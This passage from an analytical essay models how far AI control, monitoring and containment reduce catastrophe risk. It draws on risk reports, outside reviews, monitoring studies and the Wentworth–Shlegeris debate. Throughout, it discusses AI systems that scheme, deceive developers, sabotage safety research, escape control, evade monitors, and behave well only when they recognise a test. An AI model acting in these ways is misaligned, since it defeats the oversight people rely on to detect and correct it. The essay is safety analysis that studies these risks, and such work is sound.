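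These guidelines mostly describe practices and do not give a value for m. A developer could follow all of them and still not know whether its defences remove half of the hazard or nine tenths. However, the guidelines can make such numbers easier to obtain later. For example, permanent transcripts allow an outsider to repeat a search like Anthropic's and find out what the first search missed.

Mowshowitz thinks that full adoption would be far better than current practice but would still fall short of a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about an approach that depends on listing the risks. He would also count a misalignment incident from the moment a model intends or attempts one, even if a safeguard prevents it. Developers who record only successful breaches know how often harm occurred but not how often the defences stopped it. Recording attempts as well would give them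 the total they need to calculate how often the defences work, although it would omit attempts that nobody noticed.

### Anthropic's risk report

The most detailed published argument of this kind is Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). It covers models up to 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, partly because of how models behaved in controlled tests, according to the Japanese news site ITmedia (2026).

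*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how Anthropic reaches the rating. The company lists eight pathways to harm, including sabotaging safety research, planting flaws that help future misaligned models, escaping the company's control, and undermining decisions at other AI developers or in governments. It then divides misalignment into three kinds and, for each, considers roughly how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the defences are to stop that harm.

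Known misalignment is common, since Anthropic has observed it, but the company expects little harm from it. Unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts is harder to rule out, so Anthropic's argument about it is weaker, though the company also expects little harm from it. Anthropic claims that its defences are "likely" to mitigate a catastrophe from either kind. The third kind is severe, unknown misalignment that appears across a wide range of situations. Anthropic considers this very unlikely, and says only that its defences are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm.

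AI control is meant for severe, pervasive misalignment, the case in which Anthropic claims least for its defences. The low overall risk rating depends more on evidence that current models are not misaligned in this way. A modeller would be wrong to treat that rating as evidence of a small m, because it mostly reflects a low probability of misalignment.

The argument about known and context-dependent misalignment is easier to turn into numbers. For harm that is still reversible and comes from internal use, it has four steps: a misaligned model will probably make several attempts, many of these will probably happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors will probably detect at least one, and staff will probably prevent the catastrophe. If each step has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole chain holds in 41 percent of cases and 59 percent of the harm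 gets through. At 95 percent a step, the chain holds in 81 percent of cases and 19 percent of the harm gets through. Most people would call a step "likely" at either level, so the same wording is compatible with both m = 0.59 and m = 0.19.

The post identifies its most important claim as the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Much of the remaining argument takes the form "we have not seen this, so it is probably rare", which works only if models cannot hide it, so much of the argument fails if the claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the claim has a 5 percent chance of being false, and that the risk is 1 percent if it is true and 30 percent if it is false. The total risk is then about 2.5 percent, and more than half of it comes from the possibility that the claim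 is false. Anthropic's own list of limitations begins with the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

To cover risks outside the eight pathways, Anthropic also argues that its list of threats is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The LessWrong post calls both arguments unsatisfying and interprets the first as amounting to the company having tried its best to think of other pathways. In a numerical model, the leak term for unlisted routes would represent this remaining risk, and setting it to zero would be hard to justify.

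The report also shows how an incident can affect such an argument. Anthropic had argued that severe misalignment does not arise unless someone deliberately trains it, and that it would be obvious if it did. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company said it was less confident about this. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the AISI incident when it published the report. The report gives no change in probability for either admission, so readers can see the direction of the update but not its size.

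### What outside review adds

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) checks the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review on these terms can find weak inferences, but it cannot establish that the monitors work as well as the report claims.

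METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR and Anthropic could therefore agree that the risk was low and still disagree about how close the models were to a more dangerous level, which matters more when modelling a fast takeoff.

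The word "low" is also too vague to serve as a hazard rate. Some assessors might use it for the hazard of about 0.5 percent a month at which Gan's scenario starts, while others would reserve it for a hazard a hundred times smaller. Over a year, the first gives a probability of catastrophe of about 5.8 percent and the second about 0.06 percent. The AI Futures Project similarly complains that an existing METR risk report contains no quantitative estimates, even though a cap on risk would need them. Until assessors publish numbers, modellers who use their ratings have to choose the numbers themselves, and should show how the results change across the whole range that each rating could cover.

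## Testing whether protection weakens as capability grows

A test measures how well defences work against the models that exist at the time. In a race model, capability keeps rising, and most of the danger may come from systems that nobody has built yet. An analyst who uses one measured value of the remaining fraction at every capability level assumes that protection never weakens. It is better to make the remaining fraction a function of capability, m(F), and to check how much the result depends on the shape of that function.

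### Three shapes

As systems become more capable, protection could stay constant, decline gradually, or collapse at some level of capability. It might stay constant if a defence works regardless of what the system knows, such as running it on a machine with no network connection, or if monitors improve as fast as the systems they watch. It would decline gradually if a monitor missed slightly more harmful actions with each new model. It could collapse if several defences relied on one condition, such as developers being able to read a system's reasoning, and that condition no longer held.

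How much the shape matters depends on where in the climb the danger lies. Gan assumes that at full speed the hazard per unit of capability grows ninefold between the start and the end of the takeoff period. Three quarters of the total hazard then comes from the upper half of the capability range. With a total of 1.386:

H = 1.386 × (0.25 × m in the lower half + 0.75 × m in the upper half)

| Hazard removed in the lower half | Hazard removed in the upper half | H | Probability of catastrophe |
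|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.277 | 24% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.901 | 59% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.485 | 38% |

Averaging 80 and 20 percent would set m to 0.5 everywhere and give a probability of 50 percent, whichever half had the better protection. The difference between 59 and 38 percent comes entirely from Gan's assumption about how the hazard is divided between the halves. If it were divided evenly, both cases would give 50 percent. If nine tenths of it were in the upper half, they would give 64 and 30 percent.

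The next table applies smoother and sharper versions of m(F) to Gan's hazard. All the values of m are invented.

| Shape | Path of m | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.2 throughout | 24% |
| Gradual decline in protection | Rises in a straight line from 0.2 to 1 | 64% |
| Collapse at F = 0.5 | 0.2, then 1 | 67% |
| Collapse at F = 0.75 | 0.2, then 1 | 55% |
| Collapse at F = 0.9 | 0.2, then 1 | 41% |

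A collapse does less harm than this gradual decline if it comes after F reaches about 0.59, but a collapse is much harder to anticipate. At full speed, F passes 0.9 only about ten days before the end of the 18 months, so defences that collapse at that point could pass every test for more than 17 months and still leave a 41 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan says that danger rises with capability partly because a stronger model is more likely to pursue unintended goals, and partly because it is better able to escape control. His hazard therefore already allows for some weakening of the defences that a laboratory has at full speed. An analyst who also raises m to account for this weakening counts it twice, because m covers only additional defences.

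### The gap between system and overseer

A system's capability alone may not predict well whether a defence will hold. A monitor that easily supervised last year's models may struggle with this year's, while a better monitor may supervise both. This suggests that m depends less on F than on the difference in capability between the system and whatever oversees it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call a broad version of this difference the capability-control gap. It is the capabilities of AI systems minus the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand and interrupt AI behaviour. They note that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the gap is only conceptual shorthand until both are defined on the same scale. A widening gap doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards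 may be stronger than they need to be, and a constant gap may already be unsafe.

A modeller can make the idea more precise for a single overseer. Let V be the overseer's capability on the same scale as F. Suppose that a harmful attempt has odds of 1 to 4 of getting past an overseer that is as capable as the system, and that these odds double whenever the gap widens by a quarter of the climb:

m / (1 - m) = 0.25 × 16^(F - V)

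If the system and the overseer both start at zero, the shape of m(F) depends on how fast the overseer improves. The table uses Gan's hazard again.

| How the overseer improves | m at the end of the climb | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as the system | 0.2 | 24% |
| Always matches the best system of three months earlier | 0.5 | 41% |
| Half as fast as the system | 0.5 | 42% |
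| Not at all | 0.8 | 57% |

The same relationship between gap and protection can therefore leave protection constant or make it decline. Protection could also collapse if the odds rose much more steeply with the gap.

The overseer that is always three months behind is probably the most realistic case, since developers need time to test a model before they rely on it to supervise others. Early on, the delay hardly matters because capability rises by only about 0.03 on the scale in three months. By the end, it rises by 0.51 in the same time, so protection weakens even though the developer updates its overseer as promptly as before. An analyst who assumed a fixed gap in capability would miss this.

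The capability gap between the system and its overseer is usually a better starting point than F alone, because a model in which m depends only on F cannot represent a developer that improves its monitors. The gap does omit some risks. A stronger system may find routes to harm that no overseer watches, however capable the overseer is. An overseer that matches the system may also share its bad aims, in which case extra capability makes the overseer less useful.

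### Signs that protection is weakening

OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. According to the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI tested how much information a monitor needs to catch the model in various scenarios. One monitor saw the model's inputs and written-out reasoning, another saw its inputs, outputs and tool use, and a third saw the full context. OpenAI measured recall, the share of relevant cases that a monitor catches. In some tests it left the model's behaviour alone, and in others it gave the model incentives to evade monitoring.

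A fall in the recall of a monitor that reads only reasoning shows that one layer has weakened, but how much the defences weaken as a whole also depends on the other layers. Suppose a reasoning monitor and an action monitor each miss 20 percent of harmful attempts, independently, so that 4 percent get past both. If the reasoning monitor's miss rate rises to 60 percent, 12 percent get past both. The remaining hazard has tripled, which is serious, but the defences still stop 88 percent of attempts.

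The comparison also covers only a few generations of models from one company. Astra may be harder to monitor because it is more capable, or because OpenAI trained it differently. If training is the cause, a later model could be both more capable and easier to monitor. A decline between two models could be part of a gradual loss of protection, the start of a collapse, or a one-time setback.

Later systems may also cause harm more often without safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers switch off the safeguards and run two models in the same simulation. The earlier model completes an unrequested harmful action in 5 percent of runs, and its successor does so in 23 percent.

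With the safeguards off, such a result measures the danger that defences would have to reduce, and doesn't directly measure m. It also combines inclination with ability, since a model could score low because it did not try or because it tried and failed. But if the same 4.6-fold increase applied to attempts that could cause a catastrophe, defences would have to improve to keep the remaining danger constant. A developer with m = 0.2 for the earlier model would need m = 0.043 for the later one. If m stayed at 0.2, defences would remove the same percentage of the danger, but the remaining danger would be 4.6 times as great.

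Weakening defences can look stable if models recognise tests and behave well in them. Suppose that, in tests the models do not recognise, harmful actions get past the defences 20 percent of the time for one model and 40 percent for its successor. If the first model recognises a fifth of its tests and the successor recognises three fifths, and both behave well in those tests, testers will measure 16 percent for each. More frequent recognition of tests is not evidence that defences have weakened, but it makes a stable measured rate weaker evidence that they have held.

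Artificial tests can also exaggerate the danger. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* cites audits by Google DeepMind in which Gemini models sabotaged work in about 2 to 3 percent of simulated tasks. When the auditors made the scenarios more natural, the rate dropped to fractions of a percent. This suggests that contrived incentives caused much of the sabotage, at least in those models. If the models had been behaving well mainly because the original scenarios looked like tests, one would expect the rate to rise.

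### Whether overseers can keep up

More capable AI also produces better monitors. EleutherAI models this contest by dividing the AI labour that builds future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Humans and cooperative systems find and fix misbehaviour. Uncooperative systems work on avoiding notice, and growing automation adds behaviour that is hard to observe even when nobody is hiding it. The share of misbehaviour that developers can see is:

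observed share = coverage / (coverage + evasion)

Misbehaviour that developers observe still does harm until they fix it. In the central version of the model, they observe 50 percent of misbehaviour at the start and have fixed about 28 percent. Without extra effort, the uncooperative share of AI labour grows from 5 percent to about 25 percent. EleutherAI's equations imply that by then the observed share of misbehaviour has fallen to about 34 percent and the fixed share to about 19 percent. The unfixed share, the nearest counterpart to m, rises from 0.72 to 0.81.

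The decline is gradual, and additional effort can limit it. EleutherAI estimates that tripling investment in monitoring, relative to total investment in AI development, would keep the uncooperative share below 10 percent, its threshold for high risk. Fixing known problems six times as fast would do the same. But even extremely fast repair would leave the share at about 8 percent, because developers can fix only the problems they have observed.

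The evidence for most of these numbers is weak. EleutherAI assumed the starting value of 50 percent, partly because monitors in artificial tests caught between 30 and 90 percent of hidden side tasks, depending on what the monitors could see. It also assumes that uncooperative systems are twice as effective at evasion as cooperative ones are at monitoring, and has no strong reason to rule out a factor of ten. Finally, it assumes that all of today's misbehaviour spreads itself to later systems. If only a tenth did, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5 percent. The model is more useful for showing what would make protection decline than for predicting a decline.

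Cybersecurity provides some evidence that protection stays constant. According to EleutherAI, the share of breaches that organisations detect themselves has stayed near 43 percent for a decade, while the time to detection has fallen from about 205 days to 11. Attackers and defenders both changed their methods over that period, so this is roughly what one would expect if protection depended on the gap between them. But the attackers were mostly people with abilities similar to the defenders', and changes in the kinds of attack may have affected the average.

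Developers can also give oversight more computing power. In Gan's scenario, computing power grows eightfold over the 18 months, so a fixed share for oversight grows eightfold too. But if the amount of AI work grows at the same rate, that share allows only as much scrutiny of each action as before. The developer could then scrutinise actions more closely only by raising the share or by concentrating on the most dangerous ones.

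The benefit of extra scrutiny also matters. In the earlier example, the odds of a successful attempt rise 16-fold if the overseer never improves. Suppose the developer could devote the full eightfold increase in computing power to scrutinising the same number of actions. Each of the three doublings would then have to cut the odds by a factor of about 2.5 to hold m at 0.2. That may be possible for monitors that benefit from examining an action many times. It's unlikely for a monitor that lacks the knowledge to recognise the danger, since it would mostly make the same mistake each time.

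Records from recent models are encouraging at first sight. EleutherAI reports that OpenAI's monitoring of ordinary use found deception in about 4.8 percent of cases for o3 and 1.6 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Across five of Anthropic's 2026 model cards, which each describe a model and its test results, known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months on a fixed set of audits. Developers can evidently reduce problems they know about.

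These figures measure observed misbehaviour, which is the true rate multiplied by the share that monitors catch. A threefold fall could mean that models deceive a third as often, that monitors catch a third as much of the deception, or some mixture of the two. Fixed audits have a related weakness, because developers may correct the behaviour an audit covers but not similar behaviour elsewhere.

Re-examining old models with new tools can separate these explanations. A stored model cannot develop new ways to avoid notice, but the tools for examining it keep improving. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* interprets rising catch rates on such a model as an estimate of what the original audits missed. If successive audits converge, auditors have probably found nearly everything.

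Suppose an audit at release finds misbehaviour in 2.5 percent of tasks, and later audits of the same model find 4 percent, then 4.8, then 5. The release audit probably caught about half of the misbehaviour. If a later model's release audit also finds 2.5 percent, but its re-audits converge on 10, that release audit caught only a quarter, so monitoring became half as effective even though both release audits reported the same rate.

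EleutherAI found that scores for misaligned behaviour tend to rise when Anthropic re-scores the same model with newer audit tools. This is good evidence that the tools are improving, but it is also evidence that earlier audits missed things, which makes any value of m based on those audits less reliable. The comparison is imperfect because the tests and the AI judges that mark them changed between model cards, and a newer test may just be harsher. The scores have not yet converged, so nobody can calculate the missed share from them. Re-audits also come too late to protect anyone from the model they examine, and can only correct the analyst's expectations about the next one.

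### Gan's fading knowledge

In Gan's extended model, safety knowledge loses half its value over the full rise in capability instead of keeping all of it. The loss depends only on how far capability has risen since the laboratory gained the knowledge, so a late discovery loses less value than an early one.

The same rule can represent defences that fade smoothly. If additional safeguards remove 80 percent of the hazard at the start and fade at this rate, they remove 55 percent by the end. With the rest of the scenario unchanged, the probability of catastrophe is about 40 percent, compared with 24 percent if protection stays constant.

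Fading matters considerably to Gan's main question of whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly hazard and delay. His scenario caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month and the delay in reaching any level of capability at 12 months. He proposes spending a year solely on safety research and then following the full-speed path of development. Computing power quadruples during that year, so following the path takes only an eighth of the available computing power instead of half, and safety research can use the rest.

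The strategy depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. The table gives the productivity required, where 1 is the value Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's judgments.

| Safety knowledge kept over the climb | No strategy works below | Gan's strategy works from |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Half | 0.49 | 1.07 |

If half of the knowledge fades, the strategy fails even at the fitted productivity. The lower limit falls slightly because Gan rescales the hazard in each version to keep the full-speed probability at 75 percent. The lower limit is loose, so the range between 0.49 and 1.07 is mostly unresolved. Some other strategy might work there, but Gan has not identified one.

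Fading also makes a pause less effective. A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which the laboratory redirects its capability research effort to safety, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if no knowledge fades, but only to 31 percent if half of it does.

Gan finds that waiting to start, so that a laboratory's research has less time to lose value, hardly helps by itself. Moving the start from the first day to month 2.1, the best date, gains only 0.03 percentage points. Waiting becomes worthwhile if safety research also grows three times as productive over the climb in capability. The best start is then month 9.2, which gives a probability of 27 percent instead of 30.

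Some rules can even become harmful when knowledge fades. Gan tests a hazard ceiling that a laboratory enforces by slowing development, tuned to use the same year of delay. The ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10.5 percentage points when knowledge lasts, but raises it by 1.9 points when half of it fades. Slowing down keeps dangerous systems in use for more months, and the fading knowledge no longer compensates for that.

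These results support testing for gradual decline, but they do not cover collapse. In Gan's model, knowledge shrinks by the same proportion with each equal gain in capability, and nobody has measured that proportion.

### Observations that would tell the shapes apart

The simplest test is to run one defence against successive models on the same set of tasks. Testers need about 290 independent attempts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 20 to 30 percent. Two models are too few to show whether the failure rate is rising steadily or accelerating, because a straight line and the start of a steep curve fit any two points equally well.

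EleutherAI recommends testing models of different ages with audit tools of different ages. Developers could use the same approach for AI overseers. The table gives invented results for three generations of each, as the percentage of harmful attempts that get through.

| | Overseer 1 | Overseer 2 | Overseer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| System 2 | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| System 3 | 50% | 33% | 20% |

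Here protection depends only on the capability gap between system and overseer. Each system gets past an overseer of its own generation 20 percent of the time, so protection stays constant as long as overseers keep pace. If only the system's capability mattered, all three overseers would do equally well against a given system. If the failure rate rose along the diagonal, where system and overseer are from the same generation, protection would be declining even with up-to-date overseers.

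Developers can also use such a table to anticipate some collapses in protection. Testers who pair a weak overseer with a strong system create a larger gap than developers allow in practice. If the result for System 3 and Overseer 1 were 95 percent instead of 50, developers would know that protection fails abruptly somewhere beyond a gap of one generation, and they could treat that gap as a limit. They could not use the table to anticipate a collapse that depends on an ability no current system has.

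Trends in observed misbehaviour offer weaker evidence. EleutherAI sampled many possible futures and found that 35 percent ended well, defined as keeping uncooperative work below 10 percent of AI labour. When AI contributed as much as humans to AI development, observed misbehaviour was no higher than today in some futures, and 60 percent of those ended well, compared with 29 percent of the rest. When AI contributed five times as much as humans, the gap widened to 79 versus 22 percent. But for every good future there was a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of it. Seeing no rise in misbehaviour can therefore raise confidence that defences still work without establishing that they do.

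Even poor monitors should usually reveal a sudden increase in misbehaviour. If developers observe only a tenth of it, a jump in the true rate from 5 to 50 percent raises the observed rate from 0.5 to 5 percent. EleutherAI expects a temporary rise of this kind because uncooperative systems need time to develop new ways of avoiding notice. But if monitors stop working while the true rate stays the same, observed misbehaviour falls, and a developer could mistake this for progress.

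When observed misbehaviour falls, the models may be behaving better or the monitors may be missing more of it. Testers can check which by planting harmful actions in the activity that monitors inspect. If the monitors still catch the same share of planted actions, the models have probably improved, but if that share falls too, the monitors are getting worse. The planted actions must resemble what a capable system would do, which becomes harder to ensure as systems surpass the people who write the tests.

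All these comparisons take time. In Gan's full-speed scenario, capability rises from the midpoint to the end of the takeoff in about three months. If testers need three months to compare a new system with several overseers, their results for a system at the midpoint will arrive when the takeoff is over.

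## Counting the danger that comes after the controlled period

The most common error in estimating how much control reduces risk is probably to stop counting danger when control stops working. Suppose monitoring and containment halve the probability of catastrophe over an 18-month takeoff period. An analyst who reports that they halve the total risk from AI is assuming that the danger ends after those 18 months. If it continues, some of the catastrophes that the defences seemed to prevent will happen later.

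### Delay and prevention

A constant hazard of 1 percent a month makes catastrophe certain eventually. The chance of surviving t months is e^(-0.01t), which falls towards zero as t grows, and the expected wait is 1/0.01, or 100 months. Defences that halve the hazard double the expected wait to 200 months, but catastrophe is still certain eventually.

Now suppose that the hazard also falls by 3 percent a month, for example because safety research keeps improving. The cumulative hazard over all future time is then finite:

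H = 0.01 / 0.03 = 0.333

The probability that catastrophe ever happens is about 28 percent. Halving the hazard lowers H to 0.167 and the probability to about 15 percent. This time the reduction is permanent. The table compares the two cases using these illustrative hazards.

| Period | Constant 1% | Constant 0.5% | 1% at first, then falling | 0.5% at first, then falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 45% | 26% | 24% | 13% |
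| 10 years | 70% | 45% | 28% | 15% |
| 50 years | 99.8% | 95% | 28% | 15% |
| No end | 100% | 100% | 28% | 15% |

In both cases, halving the hazard cuts the probability of catastrophe over the first five years by a little under half. Someone who looked only at those years could not tell whether the defences prevent catastrophe or delay it.

According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), humanity can survive the dangers it creates through technology in the long term only if the cumulative hazard is finite. If technology stops at a level where the hazard is positive and remains constant, catastrophe is inevitable. Containing AI systems of a fixed capability for ever would therefore be safe only if the remaining hazard kept falling.

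The hazard also has to fall fast enough for the chance of survival to level off above zero. For example, a hazard of 1/(100 + t) in month t starts at 1 percent and falls towards zero, but the chance of survival is 100/(100 + t), which also falls towards zero. After 200 months it is 33 percent. Halving this hazard raises the 200-month chance to 58 percent, but the chance of survival still falls towards zero over time.

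A cap on monthly risk has the same weakness. If three companies each stayed at the AI Futures Project's example limit of 1 percent a month, the probability of catastrophe would reach 97 percent after ten years. Gan calculates that his hazard ceiling of 0.0492 a month, with a takeoff of at most 30 months, guarantees only that the probability stays below 77.2 percent. The risk in his simulations is much lower because the hazard is usually well under the ceiling. He notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability directly.

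Partial defences therefore prevent catastrophe only if something else eventually ends the hazard. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that further development can lower risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making society rich enough to pay for more safety. For AI, the usual hope is a reliable solution to alignment. In the example above, doubling the hazard's rate of decline from 3 to 6 percent a month lowers the total risk exactly as much as halving the hazard. An analyst should therefore ask how a defence affects both the hazard and its rate of decline.

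### Wentworth's case against control research

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) argues that control leaves most of the danger in place. He divides the future into two phases. In the first, developers have systems of roughly human ability that can greatly speed up research. In the second, they build superintelligence, which he expects to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone has first solved some hard alignment problems.

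Wentworth describes control research as dealing only with scheming during the first phase. Scheming means that an AI system deliberately deceives its developers to pursue its own aims. He considers estimates of 2 to 20 percent sensible for the chance that early systems scheme successfully. But he thinks most of the danger comes later, mainly from mistaken confidence.

In his central scenario, which requires no deception, a company asks its early AI systems to work out how to align a superintelligence. They produce what he calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The researchers accept it because their experience is with weaker systems and they cannot test it on a superintelligence without risking disaster. The company then builds the superintelligence and discovers the mistake too late, if at all.

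Wentworth lists several variations. A system may tell researchers that their favourite ideas will work. A large organisation may adopt a simplified version of a good solution, and that version may fail. Researchers may also correctly establish that a system is not scheming, and then trust its proposals too much. In that case, the success of the control programme contributes to their false confidence.

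Adding more phases does not remove the problem. If several generations of AI separate today's systems from superintelligence, each has to help make the next one safe and able to continue the work, and a serious mistake at any point can undermine every later generation.

### The two phases in numbers

Wentworth gives no figure for the second phase. A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* supplied one, along with guesses about what an extra billion dollars would achieve. The chance of surviving both phases is:

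survival = (1 - first-phase risk) × (1 - second-phase risk)

| Extra spending | First-phase risk | Second-phase risk | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% | 0.90% |
| $1 billion on control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 10% | 98% | 1.80% |

Control halves the first-phase risk but lowers the total risk only from 99.10 to 99.05 percent. Even perfect control would raise the chance of survival only to 1 percent. The same money spent on alignment adds 0.90 percentage points to the chance of survival, 18 times as much as halving the first-phase risk does.

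The commenter still concludes that society should spend billions on both, and that the model is not really a case against control research. The commenter reasons that each billion roughly doubles the odds of surviving the phase it is spent on, and that this is cheap for the benefit in both cases.

That conclusion follows if we are only asking whether control is worth funding at all. With 8 billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points saves 4 million lives in expectation, at $250 each. But the conclusion does not follow if control and alignment compete for the same money or researchers. On the commenter's assumption, the next billion dollars does the most good in whichever phase is more dangerous, so alignment would come first until the second-phase risk had fallen to about 10 percent. That would take nearly ten doublings of the odds. The reply therefore supports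 Wentworth's ranking, although it also gives control some value.

The ranking changes at lower levels of second-phase risk, but where it changes depends on how we interpret the fall from 99 to 98 percent. The fall could mean that alignment spending removes one percentage point of risk whatever the starting level, or that it doubles the odds of survival. The next table illustrates both interpretations, with control always halving a first-phase risk of 10 percent.

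| Second-phase risk | Survival, no extra spending | With control | With alignment, one point | With alignment, odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.90% | 0.95% | 1.80% | 1.78% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 9.5% | 9.9% | 16.4% |
| 82% | 16.2% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 47.5% | 45.9% | 60.0% |
| 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% | 81.9% | 85.3% |

If alignment spending removes one percentage point of risk, control is the better investment when the second-phase risk is below 82 percent. If it doubles the odds, control is better only when that risk is below about 10 percent. Someone who puts the risk from superintelligence at 50 percent therefore can't rank the two without estimating how quickly alignment work reduces that risk, which nobody has measured.

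### Control as a source of safety research

These figures all rest on the assumption that control has no effect on the second phase. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of the main proponents of AI control, rejects that assumption in his reply to Wentworth. He considers getting useful work out of AI systems that are scheming against their developers to be part of control research. He admits that the field has mostly studied how to stop such systems from causing a sudden catastrophe, because that problem is technically simpler. He also expects control to reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, so his controlled period extends somewhat past Wentworth's.

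In the commenter's example, control would need to reduce second-phase risk only slightly to match alignment spending. If it halves the first-phase risk and also lowers the second-phase risk from 99 to about 98.1 percent, the chance of survival is 1.80 percent, the same as with alignment spending. Neither side has evidence precise enough to detect such a small difference.

The first phase may also change the danger in the second. Shlegeris suggests that escaped AIs might push developers into building an uncontrollable superintelligence that they would otherwise have avoided. Another commenter points out that a system could secretly ruin safety experiments. Suppose the first-phase risk is 10 percent, half of the futures that survive it contain hidden sabotage, and the second-phase risk is 99 percent with sabotage and 90 percent without it. Overall survival is then about 5 percent. If control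 halves the first-phase risk and stops all the sabotage, survival rises to 9.5 percent, and most of the gain comes from stopping the sabotage.

The earlier example of a falling hazard shows how much depends on research. With a starting hazard of 0.01 a month, a remaining fraction m and a monthly rate of decline g:

H = 0.01 × m / g

If control halves the hazard and g stays at 0.03, the total risk is 15 percent. If work by controlled systems also doubles g, the total risk falls to 8 percent. If control instead halves g by taking resources from safety research, its benefit disappears, much as in the earlier example of Gan's laboratory.

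For this to work, people must be able to check the research. Suppose controlled systems propose 100 solutions to an alignment problem, and 20 of them would work. If reviewers accept those 20 and reject 90 percent of the rest, 71 percent of the accepted solutions work. If they reject only half of the rest, a third do. Asking for ten times as many proposals gives the company more to choose from, but the share that works stays at a third. A scheming system could lower the share further by proposing flawed solutions that reviewers are likely to accept.

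Shlegeris and Wentworth disagree about how hard the checking is. Shlegeris thinks a system would struggle to give the same wrong answer, with a consistent justification, each time someone rephrased the question. Wentworth replies that the system could repeat a natural mistake, or one that most experts already believe, which is another case of the shared failure problem.

Success in other fields would be weak evidence that a system's alignment research is sound. Wentworth expects AI systems to make real, checkable discoveries elsewhere while still producing slop about alignment. Training rewards answers that evaluators like, so when evaluators can't tell whether an answer is right, their predictable biases determine which answers are rewarded. Evaluators can most easily check research with a measurable result, such as a monitor that catches more planted actions. They will have the most trouble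 checking claims that a method will still work on a superintelligence, and this research matters most for the second phase.

Some defenders of control have a more modest aim that partly avoids this difficulty. They want to use controlled systems to build successors that are at least as trustworthy as humans and able to take over all safety work, but not superintelligent. People would then have to judge whether a system closer to their own level deserved trust, rather than verify a complete solution for superintelligence, and control would need to last only until they had made that judgement. One commenter who favours this plan says scheming is perhaps the main obstacle to it, because a system that wanted power would also try to appear trustworthy. If the plan is the best available, early scheming matters more than Wentworth allows.

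Eight months after his exchange with Shlegeris, Wentworth wrote that they had identified their central disagreement but had not debated it. He expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. An analyst therefore can't use their exchange to estimate how far AI control would reduce the second-phase risk.

Other critics object that companies would use controlled systems to speed up capability research at least as much as safety research. Suppose that safety research lowers the hazard by 5 percent a month while capability research raises it by 2 percent, for a net fall of 3 percent. Doubling both rates makes the hazard fall by 6 percent a month, and the total risk drops from 28 to 15 percent. But if safety research lowers the hazard by 2 percent a month and capability research raises it by 3 percent, catastrophe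 is eventually certain at either speed, and doubling both rates makes its probability reach a half after about 44 months instead of 53. In this example, extra research labour helps only if safety research was already lowering the hazard faster than capability research raised it, or if the labour speeds up safety research more than capability research.

Control may recover more lost effort in safety research than in capability research, because scheming systems may hold back more on safety. Progress in capability is easier to measure, and poor effort there is easier to notice. A commenter doubts this, because an early system might fear a superintelligence as much as people do and so prefer to sabotage capability research. The argument also raises a problem for control's defenders, because if poor safety research is hard to notice, it is also hard to check, and their plan depends on being able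 to check it.

### When the danger ends in Gan's model

Gan's model includes hazard only during the takeoff period, because the AI Futures Project's 75 percent covers only that period. He therefore assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, for example because a final system that is still under control can help align its successors. Defenders of control hope for something close to this, but Wentworth thinks it will probably fail.

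Under this assumption, the danger drops sharply as soon as a full-speed takeoff ends. The state hazard alone is 0.60 a month on the last day of the takeoff and zero the next day, although the same system is still in use.

In an appendix, Gan tests two versions in which the danger continues after the takeoff. In both, a state hazard remains and declines as safety research continues at its usual rate. In one version, the state hazard drops sharply at the end of the takeoff before this decline, so that a quarter of the cumulative hazard comes afterwards. In the other, it starts the decline from its full level, and his equations imply that about 83 percent of the cumulative hazard comes afterwards. He rescales both versions to keep the total probability of catastrophe at 75 percent.

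The table adds illustrative defences to his three cases. These defences remove 80 percent of the hazard while they last and do not affect research.

| After the takeoff | Risk during takeoff, no defences | Total risk, defences end with the takeoff | Total risk, defences continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger ends | 75% | 24% | 24% |
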